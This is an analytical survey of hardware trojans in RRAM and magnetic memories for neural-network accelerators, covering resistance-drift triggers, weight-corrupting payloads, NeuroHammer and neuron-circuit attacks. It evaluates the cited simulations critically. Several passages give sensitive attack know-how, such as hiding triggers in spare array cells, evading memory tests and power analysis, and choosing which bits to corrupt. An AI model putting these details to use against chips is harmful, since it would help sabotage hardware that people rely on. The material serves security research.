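A voltage pulse too short to switch an RRAM cell completely can still change its resistance slightly. The change remains when the power goes off, so the effects of pulses hours or days apart can add up. In 2019 Nagarajan, Khan and Ghosh designed two triggers that use this effect and called them emerging-NVM trojan triggers, or ENTTs. They simulated a hafnium-oxide cell with an initial resistance of 47.7 kilohms and 65-nanometre transistors.

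In a separate simulation of the cell, each 2-nanosecond pulse of 1.2 volts raised the resistance by 2.21 ohms. If that rate stayed constant for 2,874 pulses, the number one of the triggers needs, the total increase would be

2.21 Ω × 2,874 ≈ 6.4 kΩ

or 13% of the initial resistance. The cells in the simulated triggers changed much more. One rose to 173 kilohms before its trigger fired and the other to 749 kilohms. The circuits do not apply exactly the same pulses as the separate simulation, and the drift also speeds up. In the cell that reached 173 kilohms, the gap between the filament and the electrode widened by two thirds, from 0.53 to 0.885 nanometres, while the resistance rose 3.6-fold. Each further widening of the gap therefore adds more resistance than the one before.

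The researchers aimed for the trigger to fire after 2,500 to 3,000 accesses. Testing might set it off if the count were much lower, while a much higher count would delay the attack and give the operating system more opportunity to detect the unusual activity.

ENTT-1 detects the drift as a delay. The signal that selects the chosen address travels along two paths, one of which has a fixed delay. The other passes through an inverter containing the RRAM cell, and the inverter switches more slowly as the cell's resistance rises. At first, a margin of 27 picoseconds prevents the two resulting signals from overlapping. After 2,890 accesses, the cell has added 128 picoseconds of delay, so the signals overlap for 101 picoseconds, just long enough for a latch to record the overlap and activate the payload. The number of accesses needed depends strongly on the inverter's design. A simpler version needed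 8,340, and with another, the trigger had not fired after 10,000.

The second design, which Nagarajan and colleagues called ENTT-2 in 2019 and ENTT-3 in 2022, detects the drift as a voltage. The RRAM cell and a pair of transistors form a voltage divider. As the cell's resistance rises, the voltage at the point where they meet falls, from 884 millivolts after the first access to 647 after 2,874. A comparator checks this voltage against a reference of 765.5 millivolts, and a latch records when the voltage is far enough below the reference. With a different type of transistor, the cell's resistance jumped from 202 kilohms to 1.68 megohms after 1,098 accesses. The researchers rejected that version because it fired too early and was difficult to control.

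In 2022 the same three researchers added another delay-based trigger, now called ENTT-2, and another voltage-based one, ENTT-4. RRAM needs about 2.2 volts, while the select signal reaches only 1 volt, so each trigger includes a circuit that raises the voltage. The new designs place two RRAM cells inside that circuit, which cuts idle power from 104 to 22 microwatts for the delay-based design and from 53 to 43 microwatts for the voltage-based one. Both new triggers take up more area than the originals.

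Memory makers place unused cells around the edges of an array to make manufacturing more reliable. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a designer or foundry could use some of these cells to hide the trojan's trigger, and put the remaining logic in gaps among the circuits that decode addresses. They estimate that an inspector would have to check about 128,000 places where array and logic meet in a half-gigabyte memory.

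RRAM also spreads writes across cells so that none wears out early. This could stop repeated accesses from reaching the same physical cell, but an attacker can connect the trigger to the address signal at a point before the memory remaps it. The trigger's own cell should last, because thousands of weak pulses amount to about one full write. A cell that survives a million writes could in principle activate the trojan up to a million times.

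### Variation between chips

The researchers simulated each of the four RRAM triggers 1,000 times at 25 °C to see how manufacturing variation would affect it. They varied the cell's initial resistance so that nearly all values fell within 5% of 47.7 kilohms. The lowest counts were 1,890 for ENTT-1, 2,120 for ENTT-2, 2,820 for ENTT-3 and 2,170 for ENTT-4, all far higher than an ordinary march test would reach.

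The researchers concluded that the voltage-based triggers are less sensitive to variation than the delay-based ones. Their numbers support this only for ENTT-3, whose lowest count is 2% below its target. ENTT-4's lowest count is 34% below its target, about the same shortfall as for the two delay-based designs.

A range of 5% is also optimistic for RRAM. Khan and Ghosh mention that variation in tantalum-oxide cells can change the low resistance by a factor of 2 to 10 and the high resistance by a factor of 5 to 100. The simulated cells use a different oxide, so these factors may not apply directly. But the initial resistance affects how fast a cell drifts, so with a wider range the trigger would probably fire much earlier than planned on some chips and much later on others. A designer might compensate by adjusting the circuit to measured cells, while a foundry employee working from a finished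 layout would have little chance to do so. Heat and a higher supply voltage also speed up the drift, so testers could use them to provoke the trigger.

Ordinary programs also add to the count when they access the chosen address. If they do so once a second on average, they reach the 2,874 accesses for ENTT-3 in 48 minutes. An RRAM cell keeps every step between accesses, whereas a capacitor would lose its charge. Nagarajan and colleagues assume that programs use all addresses equally, so they expect accidental accesses to the trigger and reset addresses to roughly cancel out. But real programs use some addresses far more than others, so the attacker would need to find one that they almost never use.

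### Switching the trigger off

An attacker who wants to stop the attack before anyone investigates has to clear the latch and, for an RRAM trigger, also return the cell to its initial resistance. If the cell's resistance stayed high, the next access to the chosen address would set the latch again.

In the 2019 design, stopping the attack and resetting the trigger takes two more addresses. Repeated accesses to the first drive a second, similar trigger, whose output clears the latch. Repeated accesses to the other send current through the RRAM cells in the reverse direction, which lowers their resistance again. To restart the attack, the attacker has to repeat the thousands of accesses that first triggered it.

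The 2022 work adds two other ways to clear the latch. One uses the two cells already in ENTT-2 and ENTT-4. The attacker lowers the resistance of one cell and then accesses the original address again, which produces a reset pulse without setting the latch. This saves area because the reset needs no extra RRAM cells. The other uses a cell that starts with a high resistance. Accesses gradually lower the resistance until the circuit produces the reset pulse. Both methods still require reversed pulses to restore the cells afterwards.

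This gives the attacker more control than the original capacitor trigger, which turns off by itself within about a millisecond. The latched capacitor trigger in *TrappeD* also stays on until the attacker resets it, but it is simpler to switch off because the capacitor discharges on its own.

### Triggers in magnetic memory

An MTJ has only two stable resistances, so it cannot store a gradually increasing count as an RRAM cell does. In their 2021 review, Khan and Ghosh therefore considered magnetic memory unsuitable for this kind of trojan. They expected phase-change memory to work because its resistance also drifts. Ferroelectric memory has a small usable range, so a trigger built from it would fire after far fewer accesses and a test could find it.

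Nair, Bishnoi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Faults based Hardware Trojan Design in STT-MRAM*, designed a magnetic trigger that works without drift. They modified the circuit to give the memory a dynamic fault, which appears only when certain operations follow one another. Standard memory tests do not detect the fault, but an attacker who knows the sequence can use it to activate the trojan. Nair and colleagues also designed a payload in which one cell disturbs another, corrupting data and reducing performance.

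A trigger that depends on the order of operations does not need to store a count for long, and the attacker can activate it quickly if the sequence is short. Once manufacturers know what to look for, they could also add a short sequence to a memory test without making it much slower, whereas a test that performs thousands of accesses is slow even if they understand the trojan.

Researchers have considered magnetic triggers that do not depend on memory accesses. An entry on Encyclopedia.pub describes using a magnetic tunnel junction in a trojan that the attacker triggers externally. The junction switches through the spin Hall effect, in which a current through a neighbouring metal layer exerts a torque on the free magnetic layer.

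### Count, area and power

The figures for the capacitor and RRAM triggers show what the attacker gains and loses by storing the count in RRAM.

| Trigger | Target accesses | Lowest count with variation | Area (µm²) | Idle power (µW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitor, about 100 fF (2019) | 260 | Not given | 203.5 | 0.879 |
| Capacitor with latch, 20 fF (2020) | 1,837 | 68 or 1,502 | 42.97 | 0.589 |
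| ENTT-1, delay | 2,890 | 1,890 | 6.68 | 104.24 |
| ENTT-2, delay | 3,114 | 2,120 | 9.15 | 21.55 |
| ENTT-3, voltage | 2,874 | 2,820 | 3.06 | 53.48 |
| ENTT-4, voltage | 3,312 | 2,170 | 8.06 | 42.68 |

ENTT-3 is the smallest trigger and, in these simulations, the most predictable. It occupies about 7% of the area of the latched capacitor trigger and requires more accesses. But it draws about 90 times as much power when idle, which matters because the trojan is inactive during testing, when someone may be measuring the chip's power.

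Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a large memory would hide this consumption. Reading 512 bits of RRAM draws about 5 milliamperes and writing them draws 51. They put the idle current of their triggers at no more than 0.62 microamperes, but 104 microwatts at 2.2 volts corresponds to about 47 microamperes, which is still only about 1% of the read current. The trigger's current would be easier to notice in a small memory or when the rest of the chip is idle, although the attacker could cut power to the trigger whenever the chosen address is inactive.

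The abstracts of the 2019 and 2022 papers both give ENTT-1's dynamic power, the power it draws while counting, as 0.426 microwatts, but their tables give 0.426 milliwatts, a thousand times more. The tables are almost certainly right, because they also list an energy of 2.1 picojoules per access, which at one access every 5 nanoseconds works out to 0.42 milliwatts.

The comparison with A2 is also misleading. The idle power that *ENTT* lists for A2, 6,210 microwatts, is the standby power of the entire processor containing A2. That figure is about 60 times the idle power of the RRAM triggers, but ENTT-1 draws at least 200 times as much power as A2's trigger alone.

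### Which neural-network workloads could drive them

The results for the capacitor and RRAM triggers come from simulations of general-purpose memory. The researchers did not build these circuits or connect them to a neural-network accelerator. Khan and Ghosh warn that attacks on memory may not work on in-memory computing, which reads and writes the cells under very different conditions.

The designs are easiest to adapt to a microcontroller such as Nordic's nRF54LM20B, in which an ordinary processor and a neural accelerator share memory. A malicious program on such a chip could access the chosen address a few thousand times and activate a payload that damages the weights. The attacker would have to run code on the device and bypass any cache that would keep the accesses from reaching the memory, but would not need to influence the network's inputs.

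Someone who can only submit inputs has much less control. A digital accelerator runs on a fixed schedule, so it generally reads a given weight the same number of times for every image. Suppose it fetches the weight from memory once per image and processes 30 images a second. ENTT-3 would then fire after 2,874 images, or about 96 seconds of normal use, regardless of what the images showed, so the attack would start for every user. A capacitor trigger would never fire under these conditions because the reads are 33 milliseconds apart and its charge lasts about a millisecond at most.

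A convolutional layer applies a small set of weights at every position in an image, so if its output has 56 × 56 positions, it uses each weight 3,136 times per image. If an accelerator fetched the weight from the same buffer address every time, it would exceed the target count of every trigger in the table except ENTT-4 during the first image, and the trojan would be active throughout testing. But accelerators often keep the weight next to the arithmetic unit to save energy, which avoids these repeated fetches.

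Activations give an attacker more control because their values depend on the image. A trigger that checks both the address and the data could count only the images that produce a certain value. If that value appears once per image, the writes are too far apart for a capacitor to add up, but an RRAM cell could do so. At 30 images a second, an attacker could set off the trigger by holding a chosen picture in front of a camera for about a minute and a half, or by showing it briefly on many occasions. Nagarajan and colleagues mention that an RRAM trigger could also require a data pattern, but they did not simulate this. The attacker would still have to find an activation value that ordinary images almost never produce.

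A trigger that counts writes to the weight memory would count few of them, because inference only reads the weights and loading a new model normally writes each address once. Analogue cells may need several pulses to reach the right conductance, but usually far fewer than 2,874. Training the network on the chip could supply enough writes, as could an attacker who can reload the model repeatedly.

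A crossbar that computes has no single address whose accesses a trigger could count, because one multiplication applies voltages to many rows at once. These voltages are also too low to cause the drift that an ENTT needs. An attacker could connect a separate RRAM trigger cell to one row through a circuit that raises the voltage, and then choose inputs that activate that row. Ordinary inputs would probably activate the same row often, and the cell would count those activations too.

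## Corrupting the stored weights

When a trigger in a weight memory fires, the payload can make the chip misread a stored value, prevent it from writing a new one, or copy data to another address. In 2019, Khan and colleagues designed a payload for each purpose, alongside their capacitor trigger, and simulated them on STT-MRAM cells. Each cell stores a bit as the resistance of a junction, low for 0 and high for 1. The error-causing payloads do not affect 0s and 1s equally, which limits what an attacker can do to a weight.

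### Lowering the clamp voltage

To read a cell, the chip passes a current through the junction and compares the resulting voltage with a reference. A second voltage, the clamp voltage, controls the current. Khan and colleagues found that a clamp voltage of 600 millivolts worked best for 0s and 1s together. They treated a read as reliable if the cell's voltage and the reference differed by at least 75 millivolts. Raising the clamp voltage by 400 millivolts reduced this margin for a stored 0 only to 135 millivolts. But lowering it by 319 millivolts reduced the margin for a stored 1 to below 75 millivolts, so the chip could misread the 1 as a 0.

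The clamp voltage comes from a chain of ten equal resistors across a 2-volt supply, which divides it into steps of 0.2 volts. After manufacture, testers select the step that gives the best reads on each chip. The trojan adds a few transistors that pull this voltage down once the trigger fires. Reads had been best at 600 millivolts and begin to fail at 281, so the trojan needs to lower the voltage by 319 millivolts. In simulation, it lowered the voltage by 400 millivolts in about 75 microseconds, but it started from 1 volt and so ended at 600 millivolts. Khan and colleagues did not show it pulling 600 millivolts down to 281. The simplest trigger also stays on for less than 75 microseconds by itself, so the attacker would have to keep writing or use a longer-lasting version.

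### Disturbing the ground rail

During a write, one end of the cell is at the write voltage and the other is connected to ground, at 0 volts. If the ground voltage rises, there is less voltage across the cell, so the magnetic layer takes longer to switch and may not finish before the write ends. A trojan can raise the ground voltage by connecting a voltage source to the ground wire, or by using the noise from a large write elsewhere in the memory.

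In the simulations, writing a 1 over a 0 failed when the ground voltage rose by more than 110 millivolts, while writing a 0 over a 1 still succeeded at a rise of 400 millivolts. The memory's own writes produce ground noise of up to 350 millivolts, which could therefore prevent a 1 from being written over a 0 without any additional voltage source.

If this payload were active while a chip loaded a new model, a stored bit would be 1 only if the old and new weights both had a 1 in that position. For example, if the old weight was +37 (00100101 in binary) and the new one was +20 (00010100), the memory would store +4 (00000100). A chip that reads each weight back after writing it would detect the difference.

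The results for reads are less clear. Khan and colleagues report that ground noise shrinks the margin for a stored 1 and barely affects a stored 0, but conclude that 0s fail first, above 400 millivolts. In either case, the memory's own writes would not produce enough noise, so the trojan would need another voltage source.

### Copying data to a second address

The copying payload connects the control wires of two rows through an extra switch, so a write to the victim's row also switches on the attacker's row. The rows share the wires that carry the data, so both store the same bits. The trojan also disconnects the circuit that normally keeps the attacker's row off. The attacker can then read the copy from an address they are allowed to use. In simulation, both cells switched at the same time. Writing two cells at once doubles the write current, which someone measuring the chip's power might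 notice.

On an inference chip, this payload would leak weights only when the owner loads or updates a model. It would leak more from a memory that also holds activations, because the chip rewrites those for every input.

A designer could also connect the rows the other way round, so that a write to the attacker's address would overwrite a weight. This version would give the attacker the most control, because they could choose every bit of the new weight, but Khan and colleagues did not simulate it.

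### What one wrong bit does to a weight

Digital accelerators typically store signed 8-bit weights in two's complement. In this format, the leftmost bit counts as −128 and the others count as +64, +32, +16, +8, +4, +2 and +1. Flipping one bit therefore changes the stored value by between 1 and 128, depending on the bit's position.

| Stored bits | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 00010100 | 16 + 4 | +20 |
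| 00010101 (last bit flipped) | 16 + 4 + 1 | +21 |
| 10010100 (first bit flipped) | −128 + 16 + 4 | −108 |

With an input of 3, the original weight adds 60 to the neuron's sum. After a flip of the first bit, it subtracts 324.

The clamp and ground payloads could not turn +20 into −108, because that requires a 0 to become a 1. They could turn −108 into +20, either by making the chip misread the first bit or by preventing the chip from writing it. Clearing the first bit adds 128 to any negative weight, so even −3 would become +125. But the attacker would have to confine the fault to that bit, and a lower clamp voltage probably affects many cells at once. If the chip misread every 1 as a 0, all the weights would become zero and the network would give the same answer for every input, which would be easy to notice. An error-correcting code can repair a single wrong bit, but not a fault that changes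 most of a word.

### Measured effects on networks

Khan and colleagues simulated only memory cells. Other researchers have measured how changes to a network's stored values affect it, but they injected the faults without a trojan.

A single random bit flip usually doesn't reduce a network's accuracy. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, repeatedly flipped one random bit in ResNet18, an image-recognition network. The median drop in accuracy was 0 percentage points when the bit belonged to an 8-bit weight, but 75 points when it belonged to one of the few numbers that such networks keep at higher precision. These are mainly the biases, which each layer adds to its sums.

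The difference comes from the size of the possible error. One flip can change a 32-bit bias by up to about 2.1 billion, while the product of two 8-bit numbers is never larger than 16,384. The 8-bit weights account for up to 99.8% of the bits in the image networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, so a random fault in the whole memory rarely hits a bias. A trojan's designer can target the biases without knowing their values, but does need to know where the software will store them.

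Attackers who know the weights can also do serious damage by changing only the 8-bit weights. *SBFA* (2025) describes a search for the most harmful bit in a large language model. For some models, flipping one chosen bit of an 8-bit weight reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

The best physical evidence comes from Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), who stored four image-recognition networks on a memory chip and disturbed the chip with electromagnetic pulses in *The Weight of a Bit*. Networks with 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point weights lost almost all their accuracy after a single injection. The pulses corrupted the exponents, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale, and produced invalid values. With 8-bit integer weights, VGG-11, a relatively large network, still classified about 70% of images correctly. The density of faults was similar in all the formats, so the difference came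 mostly from how each format represents numbers.

Breier and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Goswami and colleagues on a small device with ferroelectric memory. Electromagnetic pulses during weight loading reduced the accuracy of lightweight networks by up to 40%. The experiment used real eNVM, but a pulse affects cells less precisely than a trojan could.

Whether a fault forces a bit to 0 or to 1 can matter as much as which bit it affects. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested floating-point models, injecting faults mostly into activations. In a language model, they changed the sign bits of attention scores, which determine how strongly the model relates one word to another. Forcing these bits to 0 could increase perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, more than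 1,500-fold, while forcing them to 1 increased it by less than 10%. In exponent bits, forcing a 1 did more damage than forcing a 0, because extra 1s make numbers enormous while extra 0s make them small. A trojan that only turns 1s into 0s could therefore ruin a model by changing sign bits but have almost no effect by changing exponent bits.

### Changing the junctions instead of the circuit

An attacker who controls the fabrication process could alter the memory cells without changing the circuit. Such a change needs no trigger, but any test of the chip could reveal it.

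*S-Tune* (2024) examines this attack on a type of magnetic junction whose write current flows through a neighbouring metal layer. The attacker changes the thickness of the junctions' insulator by the same amount across the whole wafer. The resistance R grows rapidly with the thickness t:

R ∝ t × exp(k × t)

where k depends on the insulator's energy barrier. A thinner insulator therefore lets more current through during a read. If the current is strong enough to switch the free layer, reading the cell also flips it.

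The abstract describes a uniform change in thickness from 0.75 to 1.2 nanometres and a crossbar in which 0.05% of the bits have flipped. It reports the highest error rates for the handwritten digits 4 and 5, the lowest for 9, and no effect on 2, 3 and 8. *Sensitivity Analysis of SOT-MTJs to Manufacturing Process Variation*, a companion paper by Hossain, Chowdhury and colleagues from ISQED 2024, gives the same figures. The two abstracts are nearly identical, so the companion is not independent confirmation.

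The detailed results provide much weaker evidence of selective errors. The simulated network has 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, for a total of 158,800 weights, and 0.05% of these is about 80. The researchers applied the flips to a single row of weights and did not calculate which cells across the crossbar would flip at a given thickness.

They then tested the network on 100 images. Its error rate was 41% before any change. Restricting the weights to two resistance levels raised it to 58%, and the flips added only 2 percentage points, a net change of two images. After the flips, the error rates for 0, 4 and 9 rose and those for 1, 5, 6 and 7 fell, though the rate for 5 was still among the highest. With about ten images per digit, one image changes a digit's error rate by roughly ten points, so much of the pattern could be chance.

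The thicknesses are also hard to reconcile with a stealthy attack. The unmodified insulator is 1 nanometre thick, and the researchers wanted to keep the total variation below 10% because testers might detect a larger change. But 0.75 nanometres is 25% below the original thickness, and 1.2 nanometres is 20% above it. According to the simulated read currents, junctions are safe from accidental flips only if the insulator is thicker than about 1.05 or 1.1 nanometres. By that measure, the unmodified junctions would flip when read even without an attack.

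### Whether an attacker could choose the errors

A uniform change in conductance does not by itself single out a digit. If every conductance fell by 20%, every column current would also fall by 20%, and the same digit would still have the largest output. Circuits with fixed thresholds might respond less evenly, but they would not favour a digit the attacker had chosen. Flipping only some cells can cause selective errors, because each weight matters more for some digits than for others.

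*Application of Machine Learning for Correcting Defect-induced Neuromorphic Circuit Inference Errors* (Sawal and Wong, 2025) shows how stuck cells can make a simulated RRAM circuit misclassify digits. The last crossbar has a pair of columns for each digit, and the circuit selects the digit whose pair has the largest difference in current. A stuck pair of cells contributes nothing to this difference. A fault in the correct digit's columns can remove current needed for that digit to be selected, while a fault in another digit's columns can remove a negative contribution that kept that digit from being selected.

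In one example, the image showed a 6. When faults covered 20% of the last crossbar, the output for 6 fell and the output for 7 lost a strongly negative contribution, so the circuit chose 7. At 30%, it chose 8. An attacker who knew the weights and could place each fault could plan such errors in advance.

The attacker in *S-Tune* knows which weights are critical, but can adjust only one thickness for the whole wafer. They could simulate the victim's network at several thicknesses and choose the one that produces the most useful errors. Random variation between cells would still cause different flips on different chips, and a new model would change which digits the errors affect. Altering the size of individual junctions in the mask would give the attacker more control, since resistance also depends on a junction's area. But the attacker would then need to know the layout and which cell will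 hold which weight, so the attack would lose its main advantage of requiring no knowledge of the circuit.

Sorrentino and colleagues conclude from *S-Tune* that small manufacturing changes can cause selective failures. The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment does not show that an attacker could control it.

A small attack would also be hard to distinguish from natural variation. In *Evaluation of Wafer-Scale SOT-MRAM for Analog Crossbar Array Applications*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made junctions of the same general type and measured 100 of them. Conductance varied by about 10% between junctions. In a simulation based on these measurements, this variation reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 95% to 88%, a loss of 7 points, compared with the 2 points that *S-Tune* attributes to its flips. Adding noise during training recovered up to 6 points.

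### Ordinary defects in 36 real arrays

Manufacturing defects give a better idea of how much damage a few bad cells can do. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the storage company Western Digital built 36 chips, each with a crossbar of 20,000 magnetic junctions (Borders, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024, *Measurement-driven neural-network training for integrated magnetic tunnel junction arrays*). They measured the resistance of every junction in both states, which took about two minutes per chip. The median share of working junctions was 99.2%, so a typical chip had about 160 defective ones, and most of the defects were short circuits.

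The researchers used the measurements to calculate how a small network would perform on each chip. The network recognises handwritten digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, and the crossbar represents it as the difference between the conductances of two junctions. If working junctions had resistances of 10 or 20 kilohms, their conductances would be 100 or 50 microsiemens, and a difference of 50 microsiemens would represent a weight of 1. A short circuit of 500 ohms has a conductance of 2,000 microsiemens, so it would act like a weight of about 40. Borders and colleagues estimated equivalent weights of 10 to 80 for their short circuits. Flipping a working junction changes the weight by only 1, so the number of bad cells alone is a poor measure of the damage.

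| Network and array | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, run in software | 4% on average |
| Ordinary training, defects replaced with average junctions | 4.3% on average |
| Ordinary training, defects included | Below 10% on some chips, much higher on others |
| Separate training for each chip's defects | 5.2% on average |
| One network trained to tolerate short circuits anywhere | About 10% at the most tolerant settings |

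Training a separate network for each chip removed most of the damage, because the network learned to rely on other weights where a junction was defective. But a network trained for one chip did not perform as well on another, and training a new one for each of a million chips would be impractical for a manufacturer. A single network trained to tolerate defects in any position gave more consistent results. According to the abstract, its error was within 2 percentage points of the software baseline. However, training for tolerance raised the error even on a perfect array, so that baseline was itself worse.

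These results come from real junctions but not from a complete working accelerator. Borders and colleagues could not apply all 100 input voltages at once, so they calculated the column currents in software. They also replaced the defects in the second layer with working junctions, because including them during training increased the error drastically. The 5.2% average excludes three chips on which dust or other particles had damaged large areas.

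An attacker would benefit from knowing that the last layer is sensitive and that the same defects can affect networks on the same chip differently. Borders and colleagues trained 100 networks from different starting weights, and identical defects harmed some much more than others, depending on whether the defects hit important weights. Someone who knows the weights could deliberately target the cells that store the important ones.

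The measurements are also relevant to uniform changes such as the one in *S-Tune*. On one chip, the resistances of both states were considerably offset from those on most of the other chips. Borders and colleagues expected this to have a trivial effect on accuracy. Their two-minute measurement revealed the offset, and a built-in self-test of the junctions could look for a similar shift.

Training can compensate only for faults that are already present. *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a simulated spiking network reached 89% accuracy on handwritten digits even with 30% of the cells in one layer stuck at their highest conductance during training. Accuracy fell substantially more when the faults were added after training. A triggered trojan resembles the second case, because the cells it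 affects work normally while the owner measures the chip and trains the network.

Storing several copies of each layer can help a network tolerate faults it was not trained to handle. *XBTorch* (2026) reports that averaging the copies' outputs raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80% in a simulation with 20% of the devices stuck. The benefit would probably be smaller if a trojan damaged all the copies in the same way.

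### Flipping bits with heat

Bits in a crossbar might also flip without any malicious change to the chip. Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroHammer*, adapted the idea of Rowhammer to RRAM. The attacker repeatedly writes to one cell with pulses of 1.05 volts, and the current heats its filament. Some of this heat reaches the neighbouring cells. Their temperature is approximately

T = T_0 + α × R_th × P

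where T_0 is the surrounding temperature, P is the power in the hammered cell, R_th is that cell's thermal resistance and α is the fraction of its heating that a neighbour experiences. If the hammered cell warms by 500 degrees and α is 0.1, the neighbour warms by 50.

Flipping the neighbour takes both heat and voltage. To limit sneak-path currents, the memory applies half the write voltage to unused wires, so cells in the same row or column as the hammered cell receive about 0.53 volts with each pulse. This is normally too little to switch them, but an RRAM cell switches much faster when it is warm, and the small changes from many pulses eventually add up to a flipped bit.

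Staudigl and colleagues tested the attack in simulation on a 5 × 5 crossbar. The attack needed fewer pulses when the pulses were longer, the surroundings were warmer or the cells were closer together. They varied the spacing from 10 to 90 nanometres and expect the problem to grow as memories become denser. Their simulated crossbar lacks access transistors, which would keep most of the half-voltage away from neighbouring cells, and their cell model ignores random variation. They left tests on physical crossbars to future work. In a later simulation of a whole computer system, summarised by Sorrentino and colleagues, causing a memory fault took more than 40,000 writes. Sorrentino and colleagues still described the evidence as simulation-only in 2026.

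Phase-change memory that computes with analogue values may also be vulnerable to heat. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) states that temperature changes can cause resistance drift and unintended bit flips in this memory.

NeuroHammer requires no accomplice at a design house or foundry, but the attacker must be able to write to a cell next to the weight they want to change. Inference alone does not make these writes, but a malicious program on the same microcontroller might, if its data sits next to the weights and the memory does not spread writes across its cells. A trojan's designer, by contrast, can choose any address in the array in advance.

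## Attacks on neuron circuits: silencing, forced firing and weight theft

A trojan that interferes with a network's neurons, the circuits that turn the current from each column of the memory array into spikes, can ruin the network's output without changing the weights. These circuits sit at the edge of the array and are made of ordinary transistors, so the same trojan could work in chips with different kinds of memory.

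A change to the threshold is enough to disable a spiking neuron. Suppose a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron keeps 90% of its charge from one time step to the next and receives 0.3 units of new charge at every step. Its charge rises from 0.3 to 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03. If the threshold is 1, the neuron fires at the fourth step, resets to zero and starts again. But the leak grows with the charge, so the total can never exceed

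0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3

A trojan that raised the neuron's threshold above 3 would silence it, and one that lowered the threshold to 0.25 would make the neuron fire at every step.

### Silencing neurons and blocking their messages

Rajamanikkam simulated three attacks on a memristor-based spiking chip in *Understanding Security Threats of Emerging Computing Architectures and Mitigating Performance Bottlenecks* (2019). Rajamanikkam and colleagues later published the work as the article *Understanding Security Threats in Emerging Neuromorphic Computing Architecture* (2021). The chip's design resembles that of IBM's TrueNorth, with many small cores that each have their own crossbar and neurons and send each other spikes as messages over an on-chip network.

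Two of the attacks need a trojan. One trojan is in the feedback circuit that normally keeps a neuron's firing rate within limits despite changes in, for example, temperature. It makes this circuit scale the neuron's input currents incorrectly and alters the refractory period, the time after each spike when the neuron cannot fire. The other trojan, in the on-chip network, detects which pairs of neurons exchange the most spikes while the chip processes labelled examples, then delays or drops the spikes between those pairs.

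The third attack uses the sneak paths described earlier and needs no trojan. Each chosen image pushes a little charge through cells it should not reach, and over time the weights stored there change. In circuit simulations, access transistors reduced the stray charge but did not eliminate it, because the transistors also leak. Rajamanikkam does not state whether the crossbar in the accuracy tests had these transistors.

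Those tests used a network with a single layer of synapses, 784 inputs (one per pixel of a handwritten digit image) and 30 to 300 output neurons. The network learned by spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that strengthens a synapse when an input spike comes shortly before an output spike and weakens it when the order is reversed. The table gives the percentage of digits the network recognised.

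| Attack | 30 output neurons | 50 output neurons | 100 output neurons | 300 output neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.02 | 78.13 | 83.79 | 87.39 |
| Silenced neurons | 50.22 | 54.17 | 58.04 | 59.88 |
| Blocked messages | 39.92 | 42.30 | 43.30 | 46.37 |
| Sneak paths | 35.03 | 40.68 | 48.01 | 55.02 |

Silencing neurons left the network with 68 to 69% of its normal recognition rate at every size. The sneak-path attack did less damage as the network grew, with the smallest network keeping 47% of its normal rate and the largest 63%. Rajamanikkam attributes this to stray current having a more local effect in a larger crossbar.

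All three attacks were active during training, and a neuron that does not fire at the right time cannot learn properly. After training with blocked messages, the synapses of a 100-neuron network contained no recognisable trace of several digits. The table therefore mostly measures failed learning. The damage could be quite different on an inference chip that receives trained weights. An owner who trained the network on the chip would probably notice that it never worked well.

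Rajamanikkam also modelled only the trojans' effects, without estimating their area or power, and did not specify how many neurons or messages they suppressed. The simulations make it plausible that such trojans could do serious harm, but do not show how small a trojan would be enough.

A shifted threshold may also expose private data. In *model inversion*, an attacker adjusts an input until the network responds strongly to it, which can reveal what a typical training example looks like, such as a person's face. Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, tried this on simulated RRAM hardware with various faults. Shifting the neurons' thresholds made the reconstructed images up to 51.8% more faithful by a standard measure of image similarity. Disturbing individual spikes mainly reduced accuracy, and adding noise to the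 weights made the reconstructions worse. The researchers did not assume that an attacker could control the faults, but a trojan in the threshold circuit might provide that control.

### Forcing one neuron to fire

Raptis, Kling and colleagues (2025), in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, instead made a single neuron fire constantly. Their attacker is a company that supplies the chip and trains the customer's model in the cloud. The company builds the trojan into one hardware neuron at the design stage, before it knows the model. After training, it looks for the model neuron that would do the most harm if it never stopped firing. The company's compiler, the software that assigns the model's neurons to the hardware, then places that neuron on the infected circuit.

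The trigger monitors the infected neuron's output for a particular pattern of spikes. When the pattern appears, a latch permanently switches on the payload, which keeps the neuron firing even without input. In a digital chip, the payload does this by sending a false spike message from the neuron at every time step. The chip's other neurons work normally, but they receive the extra spikes and pass their effects on to the output layer.

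The attacker needs an input that produces the pattern. Raptis and colleagues found one with a method like training that adjusts the input instead of the weights. They demonstrated it on a network that recognises hand and arm gestures recorded by an event camera, which reports changes in brightness as spikes. The pattern alternated spikes and pauses for 10 milliseconds, and it took about two minutes to calculate a 15-millisecond input that produces it. The attacker has to show this input only once. In one example, the network recognised a circling left arm beforehand but mistook the same recording for a waving right hand afterwards.

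The pattern never appeared when the researchers ran all 1,341 recordings in the gesture dataset. But each recording lasts 1.45 seconds, so the test covered only about 32 minutes of input. A camera in daily use would process that much in its first hour, and a single accidental match would permanently disable the network. A longer pattern would reduce this risk.

### How much damage one neuron can do

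Raptis and colleagues simulated two faults in every neuron of three networks, one neuron at a time, to find the most harmful neuron. They counted a fault as critical if it made the network misclassify at least one example it had previously classified correctly.

| | Handwritten digits | Gestures | Spoken digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,790 | 25,099 | 404 |
| Normal accuracy | 98.19% | 86.36% | 76.59% |
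| Critical if silent | 1,324 (74%) | 2,501 (10%) | 390 (97%) |
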